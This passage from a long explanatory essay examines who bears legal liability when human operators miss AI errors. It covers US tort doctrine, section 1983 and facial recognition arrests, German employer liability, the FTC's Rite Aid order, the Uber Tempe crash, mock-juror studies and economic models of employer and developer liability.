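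Employers in Louisiana tried to get around their loss by also having the employee accept all the blame. According to the magazine Open Road (2026), a two-sentence ruling by the state's Supreme Court in November 2025 suggests that this is unlikely to work.

### The exception for punitive damages

Some courts make an exception when the plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. An employee's carelessness alone does not justify punishing the employer. Young's opinion lists the grounds in Texas, which include authorising or approving the wrongful act and recklessly employing someone unfit for the job. Evidence about hiring and training can therefore matter a great deal to a punitive damages claim, even when it would not affect ordinary compensation.

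Courts disagree about this exception too. The Colorado court refused to adopt it in *Ferrer*. Percy finds Mississippi courts on both sides, and Young cites one Texas appeals court that applied it and another that did not. Young would also require a plaintiff to show that a jury could find gross negligence, since otherwise any plaintiff could avoid the admission rule just by alleging it.

Percy replies that plaintiffs rarely have such evidence before they see the employer's documents. In *Denton v. Universal Am-Can*, an Illinois case, a trucking company's safety coordinator advised against hiring a driver whom four earlier employers had fired. The safety director approved the driver anyway, and later acknowledged that the company sometimes had to hire marginal drivers to make a profit. The driver was speeding on a suspended licence when the crash happened. The award included $35 million in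 punitive damages, and the Illinois appeal court refused to apply the admission rule. If the rule had applied from the start, the plaintiff might never have learned how the company came to hire the driver. At an insurer, the equivalent evidence might be a manager's email warning that reviewers had no time to read the files.

### Texas after *Werner v. Blake*

Texas has not yet decided whether an employer that accepts vicarious liability for its driver can also be held liable for its own poor training or supervision. In *Werner*, a family's pickup lost control on an icy interstate, crossed a 42-foot median and hit a truck driven by a Werner trainee. The crash killed a seven-year-old and severely injured three other family members. Werner accepted vicarious liability, but the trial also covered its training and supervision, and the jury awarded the family about $90 million.

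In June 2025, the Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* because it found that the pickup's loss of control was the sole legal cause of the crash. Blacklock's majority opinion left the admission rule for another case. Young wrote that lower courts remain free to proceed as before, noted that at least six Texas appeal courts have recognised the rule, and leaned toward adopting it.

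The majority's reasoning could matter more for human oversight than the open question does. Blacklock wrote that the court has never recognised negligent training or supervision as an independent tort, and that if such claims exist, the employee's negligence must also be a legal cause of the harm. The family tried to avoid this problem by alleging that Werner itself created the danger by sending an inexperienced driver into winter weather without access to weather updates. The court held that this claim, too, depended on the driver's responsibility for the crash. A lawyer for the insurer could similarly argue that a claim over giving a reviewer too little time to read the files depends on the reviewer's responsibility for the harm.

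The court has not become more open to these claims since. In *In re Home Depot U.S.A., Inc* (May 2026, FindLaw text), it repeated that it had not definitively ruled on whether a negligent hiring claim exists. It also held that Home Depot owed no duty to a motorcyclist killed by a Werner truck carrying Home Depot's goods.

The Texas legislature has enacted a version of the admission rule for commercial vehicle crashes. Under Public.Law's text of section 72.054, an employer that stipulates in time that the driver was its employee and on the job is generally liable for the driver's ordinary negligence only through respondeat superior. Plaintiffs can still bring claims that do not depend on the driver's negligence, such as poor maintenance, and can seek punitive damages in a second phase of the trial. Section 72.054 does not cover insurers. Unlike the truck-crash victims, the stroke patient could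 also sue under the Texas statute on health insurers' own carelessness.

### Cities and facial recognition

American cities cannot use the admission rule against federal civil rights claims, because they have no vicarious liability to admit in those cases. A federal statute, section 1983, lets people sue when someone acting under state or local authority violates their constitutional rights. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a city is liable under section 1983 only when its own policy or custom causes the violation, and not merely because it employs the person who committed it.

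Poor training can count as a policy, but only in extreme cases. In *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), police had failed to get medical help for a woman who repeatedly collapsed in custody. The Supreme Court held that a city is liable for inadequate training only if the failure amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights and causes the violation. A city that could have prevented $80,000 of harm by hiring a $60,000 reader has been negligent under the Hand formula, but that alone would not make it deliberately indifferent.

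*Connick v. Thompson* (2011) made the standard even harder to meet. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a crime lab report. A jury awarded him $14 million for the district attorney's failure to train prosecutors in their duty to disclose evidence. The Supreme Court overturned the award 5–4. It held that a plaintiff ordinarily needs to show a pattern of similar violations, and that four earlier reversals of convictions over withheld evidence were not similar enough because none involved this kind of evidence. Under *Canton*, a city could still be liable after a single incident if the need for training was obvious, as when it gives officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot. The majority thought the need was not obvious for prosecutors, because they have been through law school.

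Several arrests based on facial recognition software test these rules. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. A detective put that photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and who picked out Williams. This was a weak check on the software, because the software selects faces that resemble the one in the video, and someone comparing photographs with the same video is likely to make the same mistake.

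Williams sued the city and the detective. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that police would not make arrests based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. It also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review past cases in which police had used facial recognition to get arrest warrants. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Detroit's earlier training was poor enough to make the city liable.

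A city's liability could depend on how many people its police had wrongly arrested before. Detroit police had arrested Michael Oliver over another false match in 2019, before they arrested Williams, but one earlier arrest is weak evidence of a pattern. Both cases were widely known by February 2023, when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Later victims therefore have a stronger claim than the first, so this rule gives a city little reason to train officers before something goes wrong.

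A plaintiff could try to show that the need for training was obvious from the start. Police officers know what counts as grounds for an arrest, but most don't know how often face-matching software is wrong, so they resemble the untrained officers with guns more than the prosecutors in *Connick*. If a city's official policy told officers to treat a match as enough grounds for arrest, the plaintiff could rely on *Monell* directly, without proving a failure to train.

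### Germany's escape clause

Section 831 of the German Civil Code puts the burden of proof on the employer. An employer is liable for harm that a worker unlawfully causes while carrying out assigned tasks, unless it proves that it selected the worker carefully and took reasonable care over any supervision or equipment the job required. It is also not liable if the harm would have happened despite that care. The injured person does not need to know what happened inside the firm, which is an advantage over an American plaintiff whose claim is dismissed before the employer has handed over any documents.

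This defense originally suited large firms. Courts allowed a factory owner who had never met the careless worker to avoid liability by proving care in choosing the manager who hired that worker. An insurer could likewise use its reviewers' qualifications, training certificates and performance reviews to prove care, leaving the patient to sue a reviewer who might have little money.

German courts narrowed the escape mostly by applying other rules to hold firms liable. They held that a business has its own duty, under the general negligence provision in section 823, to organise its operations so that they do not endanger others. A firm accused of giving its staff an impossible job cannot defend itself by proving that it chose them well, so a six-second quota would be a problem for the insurer whatever its certificates showed. Courts also came to treat senior staff with independent responsibilities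 much like company directors. Under section 31, the firm is liable for their wrongs even if it selected them carefully.

The courts did even more with contract law. Under section 278, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own, even if it proves that it chose them well. In 1911 the Imperial Court extended this rule to a shopper injured by a falling roll of linoleum before any sale took place. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice extended it to a girl who slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket while her mother was at the checkout. The girl was not going to buy anything, but the court held that the protection arising from her mother's dealings with the shop also covered her.

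The stroke patient has a contract with the insurer, so in Germany the insurer would be liable for a careless reviewer under section 278, and its training records would not excuse it. Section 831 still matters when the injured person has no contract with the employer. If a site worker trusts an AI system's wrong signal that a crane's load is secure and a passer-by is hurt as a result, the building firm could still try to prove that it had selected and supervised the worker properly, though it would also have to defend how it organised the site.

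### Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair business practices, can act against poor training without waiting for an injured person to sue. In December 2023 it brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer around the store, search them, order them to leave or call the police. According to the commission's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff once stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

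The complaint alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had fed it low-quality images, and had not properly trained the employees who acted on its alerts or taught them that matches could be false. The company later gave staff a way to report a "bad match" and required them to use it, but the commission alleged that the company did nothing to enforce the requirement.

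The commission did not need to show that any particular employee had been negligent. A practice is unfair under the statute if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. This test is close to the Hand formula, applied to the whole programme instead of the harm to one customer.

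Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its stores for five years. For any similar biometric system afterwards, it required the company to test for errors, train its staff and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The customers whom staff had wrongly followed or searched got no compensation from the order, and they cannot sue under the statute.

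## When does the individual operator take the blame?

The Federal Trade Commission's order bound Rite Aid, not the employees who had acted on the facial recognition system's false matches. But an operator who misses an AI system's error can personally face a civil claim, a criminal charge, discipline by a professional body or punishment by the employer. The employer or its insurer usually pays a civil judgment, while the operator bears the other penalties, such as probation or the loss of a nursing licence.

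### Who pays a civil judgment

Respondeat superior adds the employer as a defendant without releasing the employee. The stroke patient could sue the reviewer alone for the full $200,000, but would normally sue the insurer as well, because few reviewers have that much money. Lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to pay "judgment-proof", and the threat of a large judgment does little to deter someone who could never pay it.

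An employer that has paid for harm caused by a careless employee can sometimes recover the money from that employee. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurer paid the father, then sued the son in the firm's name, and the House of Lords held that the son had to repay the money. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. American employers have a similar right at common law but seldom use it, because employees rarely have enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

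Some laws limit how much of a loss an employer can pass on to an employee. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to cover the losses employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. German labour courts divide the loss according to how careless the employee was. An employee pays nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary carelessness and usually the whole loss for gross negligence. The courts also consider the employee's pay and the risks of the work, so a reviewer given six seconds per file would have a good argument for paying little.

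A lawsuit can harm an operator even if they pay nothing. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on doctors' moral responsibility when they use AI, accepts that vicarious liability usually protects clinicians from paying, but argues that being sued still harms them professionally and personally. In the United States, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim for a named doctor must report the payment to a federal database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there.

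### Penalties that stay with the operator

A criminal conviction generally requires worse conduct than a civil claim does. In Arizona, for example, criminal negligence means a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. An employer might pay for the operator's lawyer, but the operator still bears the conviction and the sentence.

Professional discipline applies only to licensed professionals, such as the insurer's clinically trained reviewer. A licensing board can reprimand them, suspend them or end their career, and courts can separately sanction lawyers who file citations that an AI system invented. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that AI developers face no comparable system for eliminating poor practice. A licensing board that investigates the stroke patient's case could therefore suspend the reviewer, but would have no power over the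 software firm and probably none over the managers who set the quota.

An employer can punish an operator without going to court. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for almost any reason, whether or not anyone was harmed. The insurer could even fire the reviewer for approving a denial in six seconds when the insurer's own quota allowed no more time.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

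In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. Uber had fitted its own experimental driving system to a Volvo SUV, so it was both the developer and the employer. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described Vasquez's duties in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez was supposed to watch the road and the system, with hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Operators also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

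The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it ignored her earlier positions. Uber had not programmed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. By then it was too late to avoid the crash, and Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe.

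Vasquez looked down for about five seconds, then looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and Vasquez had spent 34% of the driving time on public roads looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

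The NTSB also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

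Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Vasquez had no disciplinary record and a few months earlier had received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, all of which an operator could show without watching the road.

A claim against Uber for negligent supervision would have been much stronger than one for negligent training. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians, and the NTSB ruled out Vasquez's knowledge of the system as a factor.

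### Why prosecutors charged only the operator

The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. The county attorney there wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). Polk gave no reasons, recommended that an expert analyse what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and sent the case back.

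Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson of Reuters reported. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed probation.

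Vasquez's lawyers disputed what Vasquez had been looking at, saying it was an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on a personal phone on the passenger seat. Vasquez had earlier told the NTSB about using the car's tablet instead, but the tablet's data contradicted this. If the lawyers' version is right, Uber's own software was part of the distraction. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether it was. The defence also argued that Uber should share the blame for sending Vasquez out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only".

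Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Uber suspended Vasquez and then laid Vasquez off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

### What employers could learn from Tempe

The settlement showed employers that it can cost them money when oversight fails, but no court ruled on which of Uber's decisions were negligent. A trial might not have clearly answered that question either. Federal law bars NTSB accident reports as evidence in damages suits, so the family would have had to prove Uber's failures in other ways.

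Employers could learn from Polk's decision that a company might remove the second operator, leave the recordings unwatched and switch off the emergency braking without facing a criminal charge. Since Polk gave no reasons, they could not tell how much worse a company's conduct would have to be to lead to one. Operators could see clearly from the plea that watching television at the wheel might end in a felony conviction. Employers could also conclude, more cynically, from the two outcomes that prosecutors may concentrate on whoever is in the driver's seat.

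Uber improved its checking before either of those outcomes, so neither can explain the change. The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, before Polk's decision and more than four years before the plea. By then it had put a second operator back in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The death, the loss of permission to test, the federal investigation and the settlement could each have prompted these changes, and one case is not enough to separate their effects.

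Some of the changes were paperwork. Before the crash, the ban on phones was part of a larger policy booklet, and afterwards each operator had to sign it separately. A signature proves that the operator knew the rule, which would help Uber in a dispute with that operator, but it does less than the chime to keep the operator's eyes on the road.

### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

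One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept running, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which gave them the wrong impression. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

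Elish also discusses the Tempe crash. Within days of it, the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but expects public blame to influence legal liability.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The cases also came to light slowly, after months of investigation. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

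Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe how the law can produce a similar result. A doctor may absorb liability for an AI system's recommendation, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer. Writing about the UK, Lawton and colleagues explain that a patient who sues the developer has to find and prove a defect in opaque software. Suing the doctor takes less evidence, and the hospital can pay because it is vicariously liable. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, but would have the same difficulty proving a defect, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

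Lawton and colleagues add that even when the hospital pays, it pays because the doctor was found to be at fault. To win the vicarious claim, the stroke patient's lawyer would have to argue that the reviewer was at fault, even if the patient blamed the quota instead.

Lawton and colleagues suggest having the AI system predict how the patient would do under each treatment, instead of recommending a treatment such as insulin. The doctor and patient would then use those predictions to decide together. The researchers think doctors would more readily accept liability for decisions they understood and controlled.

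An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that people feel less responsible when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes how 274 participants watched a drone face ten critical situations and chose how to respond to each. An AI system left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions and greyed out the rest. All the actions failed in the last round, so every participant had at least one crash. Participants with one action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

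An employer might therefore make operators feel responsible by giving them only a little choice. Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices" for this reason. The insurer's reviewer can press "approve" or "reject", and may feel fully responsible for the denial despite having no time to work out which decision is right.

### When does the operator deserve the blame?

Some operators neglect a task they could have done, which is the obvious objection to Elish. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes, and would probably have had time to use them if the television show had not been playing. Uber's failures made an inattentive operator more dangerous, but they did not force Vasquez to stream the show.

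*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers criteria for judging whether a person's assigned role is fair. The task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the abilities and support the person has, and compatible with their other duties. The paper's example of an unrealistic demand is expecting a person to take over a self-driving car instantly.

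These criteria suggest that an operator deserves blame if they took less care than a careful person would have with the same information, time and workload, and that person would probably have prevented the harm. Safety specialists use a similar "substitution test", in which they consider whether a competent colleague in the same position would have made the same mistake.

By this test, the reviewer who had ten minutes and skimmed the file deserves blame, but the reviewer with the six-second quota does not, except perhaps for certifying a review that never happened. The Therac-25 technicians do not deserve blame either, because they had no sign that anything was wrong.

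Vasquez's case is hard to judge. The NTSB's review of the research concluded that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. A careful person might well have daydreamed on the seventy-fourth trip, so it would be unfair to judge Vasquez against someone who never did. But a careful person would not have chosen to play a television show on a phone.

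If most operators had also used their phones on the job, that would suggest a problem with the job itself and count in Vasquez's favour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. But it usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of checks that found nothing, so nobody can say how common phone use was.

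Even if the operator deserves blame, the employer may deserve it too. The NTSB criticised both Vasquez, the operator, and Uber, and a civil jury could also have blamed both, but the criminal case was brought only against Vasquez.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In the United States, a jury may have to decide whether a doctor was careless in following or rejecting an AI system's advice. Several experiments have asked members of the public to make that decision in invented cases.

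Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had found the abnormality than if there had been no AI system. Penn State, reporting on a later study by the same team, adds that participants were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

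A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system takes a personal risk. If both miss a brain bleed, jurors may be lenient because the software missed it too. If the radiologist overrules a correct warning, the warning becomes evidence against the radiologist. When an operator correctly overrules the system, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit, so a jury never hears about it. An operator who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to go along with the system in doubtful cases, where an independent opinion would be most useful.

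Information about the system's error rates can reduce this effect. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were less harsh on a radiologist who had disagreed with the system if they knew how often it was wrong. If 90 of every 100 warnings are false alarms, dismissing one looks much less careless. But a hospital may not want to collect these figures, because knowing the error rate will make it harder to argue that an injury was unforeseeable.

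In the team's 2026 study, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, mock jurors considered a case in which an AI system flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist was at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

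The second reading reduced the blame by 22 percentage points even though it did not catch the bleed. The jurors' response was reasonable, since two readings suggest more care than one. But a hospital could get the same benefit in court from a second reading that lasts three seconds, unless the patient's lawyer finds out how long it took.

The earliest of these experiments concerned treatment rather than scans. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give nonstandard care offered no similar protection. Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they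 gave standard care whatever the system recommended.

In some legal systems, court-appointed experts decide malpractice liability instead of lay jurors, so Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial across several countries for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. American trials also differ from these experiments, because real jurors hear expert witnesses on what a competent doctor would have done and have to reach a verdict together. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often patients would win.

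### How employers discipline staff for AI errors

Employers have dismissed people for errors that an AI system introduced and nobody caught. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had produced it with AI without checking the titles. King Features, which supplied the list, ended its relationship with the writer, citing its ban on AI-generated content. The newspaper's editors had not reviewed the list before it went to print. The same year, the law firm Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner who had used ChatGPT, against the firm's policy, for a court filing that cited a nonexistent case.

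Both the writer and the partner deserved blame under the test above, because they could have looked up the titles and the case. But dismissing them would not by itself make either company better at catching the next invented book or case. Dismissal also costs an employer less than a second reader, and it creates a record of firm action that may help if someone sues.

Discipline can also be inconsistent. Uber classed using a phone while driving as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal. Of the 18 operators it caught breaking the phone policy before the Tempe crash, it dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training. Some of them may have committed lesser violations.

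Punishing errors may also lead staff to hide them. Many American airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report their own mistakes and the airline generally does not discipline them unless the conduct was reckless, deliberate or criminal. An insurer could do the same for reviewers who realise they approved a wrong denial. It would learn about some errors in time to reverse them, perhaps before a patient went home.

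Uber moved partly in this direction when it resumed testing. It told the NTSB that it used its new attention monitor as a coaching tool. A supervisor would now learn within the same shift that an operator had looked away, and could address the lapse before anyone was hurt.

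## Who should bear the loss, according to economic models?

Economists usually judge a liability rule by whether it leads people to take the precautions that are worth their cost. Their older models concern an employer and a worker, and explain why it can make sense for an employer to pay even when it did nothing wrong. Newer models add an AI system and its developer, but tend to treat the employer and the worker as a single party.

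### Why make the employer pay?

Suppose a worker checks an AI system's output, and a serious error the worker misses would cause $1 million of harm. Without careful checking, the chance of missing one is 1% a year. Careful checking costs the worker $2,000 a year in effort and cuts the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $10,000 to $5,000 a year, so society gains $5,000 for $2,000 of effort.

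If only the worker is liable and has $50,000 in assets, the worker can lose at most $50,000 to a $1 million judgment. Checking reduces the worker's expected payment from $500 a year to $250. Few people would spend $2,000 on checking to save $250, so the worker doesn't check. The worker would need $400,000 in assets before the threat of a lawsuit made checking worthwhile.

The employer has no reason to insist on checking either, since it pays nothing when an error causes harm. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), points out that a firm and its workers can profit from the workers' inability to pay. In this example, victims are left with an average of $9,500 a year in uncompensated losses (1% of the $950,000 that the worker cannot pay). The firm's costs leave out these losses, so it does too much of the risky work.

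A fully liable employer expects to pay $10,000 a year if the worker doesn't check and $5,000 if the worker does. It could pay the worker an extra $2,000 to check and still be $3,000 better off.

In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of this research, Kraakman (1998) reports that Sykes, Lewis Kornhauser and Steven Shavell broadly agree that the case for vicarious liability grows stronger the more the possible harm exceeds the worker's assets. If the worker could pay in full and bargaining cost little, the rule would matter little, because the employer could agree by contract to cover the worker's liability, or the worker could agree to reimburse the employer.

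Liability also affects how much risky work a firm does. *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (Shavell, 1997) explains that a firm which pays for all the harm it causes will tend to include that harm in its prices. In the example, careful checking still leaves $5,000 of expected harm, and adding the worker's effort brings the yearly cost of the work to $7,000. If the work is worth only $6,000, a fully liable firm will stop doing it, but a firm that pays only for careless errors will continue.

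Under respondeat superior, the employer pays only for harm that a worker's negligence caused, so it does not bear full liability in this sense. Checking in this example prevents exactly half of the errors, so victims with no better evidence could not show that the lack of checking "more likely than not" caused their harm. They would all lose, as with the insurer's second reader, and the employer would have no financial reason to secure the checking. Under the loss-of-chance rule, the employer would expect to pay $5,000 a year without checking and nothing with it, so checking would save it exactly what society gains.

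### When can an employer get workers to check?

A liable employer still has to persuade its workers to make the effort. Sykes argues that its success depends largely on how cheaply it can observe what they do.

If the employer can easily see whether the worker checks, it can order the worker to check, pay $2,000 for the effort and dismiss a worker who refuses. The worker's small savings no longer matter, because the penalty for not checking is certain and so doesn't need to be large.

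If the employer can see only whether harm occurred, it has to reward good results or punish bad ones. Checking lowers the chance of harm by only half a percentage point, so the worker will check only if a year without harm leaves them $400,000 better off than a year with it. Even if the employer could take all of the worker's $50,000 after an accident, it would still have to pay a $350,000 bonus for every year without one. No employer would pay that to prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Threatening to dismiss the worker after an accident has the same weakness, because the job would have to be worth $400,000 more to the worker than the next best option.

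Most employers are in between and can make spot checks. If they have a 20% chance each year of catching a worker who does not check, the threat of dismissal works as long as losing the job would cost the worker at least $10,000. Shavell notes that a firm can raise this cost by paying above-market wages. But the firm may raise wages less than would be best for society, because the higher wage is a cost to the firm, while for society as a whole it only moves money from the firm's owners to its workers. Making the firm pay exactly the amount of the harm may therefore not produce the right amount of care.

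Changing workers' pay does not reduce some kinds of carelessness. Sykes mentions risks that come mainly from momentary lapses rather than a decision to ignore the rules, and automation bias often fits that description. The employer can still reduce such errors in other ways. Kraakman lists reorganising the workplace, training and screening, and points out that an employer can use training or screening even when it cannot tell which worker was at fault. A shorter queue might help a reviewer who trusts the AI system too readily more than a bonus would.

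Sykes also considers whether vicarious liability could make workers less careful. Liability makes each worker more expensive to employ, which may push wages down, and workers who earn less have less to lose if they cause an accident. Kornhauser objected that an employer able to cut wages would already have done so. Sykes replied that this assumes workers have no bargaining power and that employers can hire unlimited numbers of them at the going wage. Both agree that workers' incentive to be careful depends on the gap between what they have with and without an accident, and Sykes expects any harmful effect on that gap to be small.

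More seriously, monitoring can produce evidence against the employer. Kraakman credits this point to Jennifer Arlen, who wrote about corporate crime, and extends it to torts that are hard to detect. Suppose victims can prove their claims for only 30% of harmful errors. Keeping detailed logs of reviewers' work would halve the errors but let victims prove their claims for 80% of those that remained. Expected harm would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, but the employer's expected liability would rise from $3,000 to $4,000. An employer concerned only with liability would not keep the logs. Kraakman suggests that a negligence rule, under which employers pay if they fail to take reasonable steps to monitor, could counter this.

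### Adding a developer

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models how liability should be allocated between the developer of an AI system and an expert who relies on it, such as a doctor, lawyer or architect. Its two rules are "AI-Operator liability", under which the expert pays for harm to others, and "AI-Developer liability", under which the developer pays if the expert followed a wrong recommendation.

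The expert chooses between a safe act, which harms nobody, and a risky act, which brings a larger benefit but sometimes injures someone. For the stroke patient's insurer, paying for more hospital care is the safe act and denying it is the risky one. The model has only one expert, so the insurer and its reviewer count as a single decision-maker for now.

The events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the system more reliable than the technology already available to everyone, and sets a price. Buyers cannot see how much it spent.
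2. The expert decides whether to buy the system.
3. The system recommends the safe or the risky act.
4. The expert can pay to check the recommendation.
5. The expert acts, and harm may follow.

Each recommendation is either sound, and therefore correct, or a hallucination, which is correct half the time by chance. If 50% of recommendations are sound, 75% are correct. Checking detects some hallucinations and never mislabels a sound recommendation as one.

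The figures below are from the paper's illustration, read as thousands of dollars and applied to the insurer. Denying care saves $4,000. Three in ten patients need the care, and denying it to one of them causes $20,000 of harm and costs the insurer $4,000 in reputation. Checking a recommendation costs $200 and reveals 80% of hallucinations.

Without advice, the insurer should pay for everyone's care, because denial would save $4,000 per patient but cause an average loss of $7,200 (30% × $24,000). The system is therefore useful only when it recommends denial. If half its recommendations are sound, 125 of every 1,000 recommended denials are wrong. The table shows the outcomes for those 1,000 files.

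| | No checking | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Denials that go ahead | 1,000 | 667 |
| Patients wrongly denied care | 125 | 25 |
| Insurer's net gain if it is liable | $1.0 million | $1.9 million |
| Insurer's net gain if the developer is liable | $3.5 million | $2.4 million |

Checking catches 100 of the 125 wrong denials. It also leads the insurer to discard 233 denials that rested on hallucinations but were correct by luck. Checking is still well worth the cost.

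A liable insurer gains by checking, because it receives all the benefits of its decision and bears all the costs. De Chiara and colleagues prove that operator liability gives the expert the right incentive both to check and to choose between the two acts.

If the developer is liable, the insurer does better by not checking. Checking would prevent $2 million of harm to patients, but the developer would otherwise pay for that harm. The insurer would pay for the checks and lose the savings from 333 denials.

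Concern for reputation can take the place of liability. If each wrongly denied patient cost the insurer $20,000 in reputation instead of $4,000, it would check these files even if the developer were liable. De Chiara and colleagues count the expert's concern for the people who might be hurt as part of this reputation cost, so a conscientious doctor may check the files regardless of the law.

Developer liability can also lead to too much checking. A liable expert would ignore a very unreliable system and choose the safe action. If the developer pays for the harm instead, an expert who cares about reputation may use the same system and check its output, even though society would be better off if the expert didn't use it.

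### Why developer liability makes AI more accurate

Under operator liability, the developer in this model spends nothing on extra reliability. Buyers can't see the improvement, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer doesn't pay for the errors. Under developer liability, each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer $30 in expected damages per file if nobody checks. At the illustration's assumed costs, a developer that starts at 50% reliability would raise it to about 63%.

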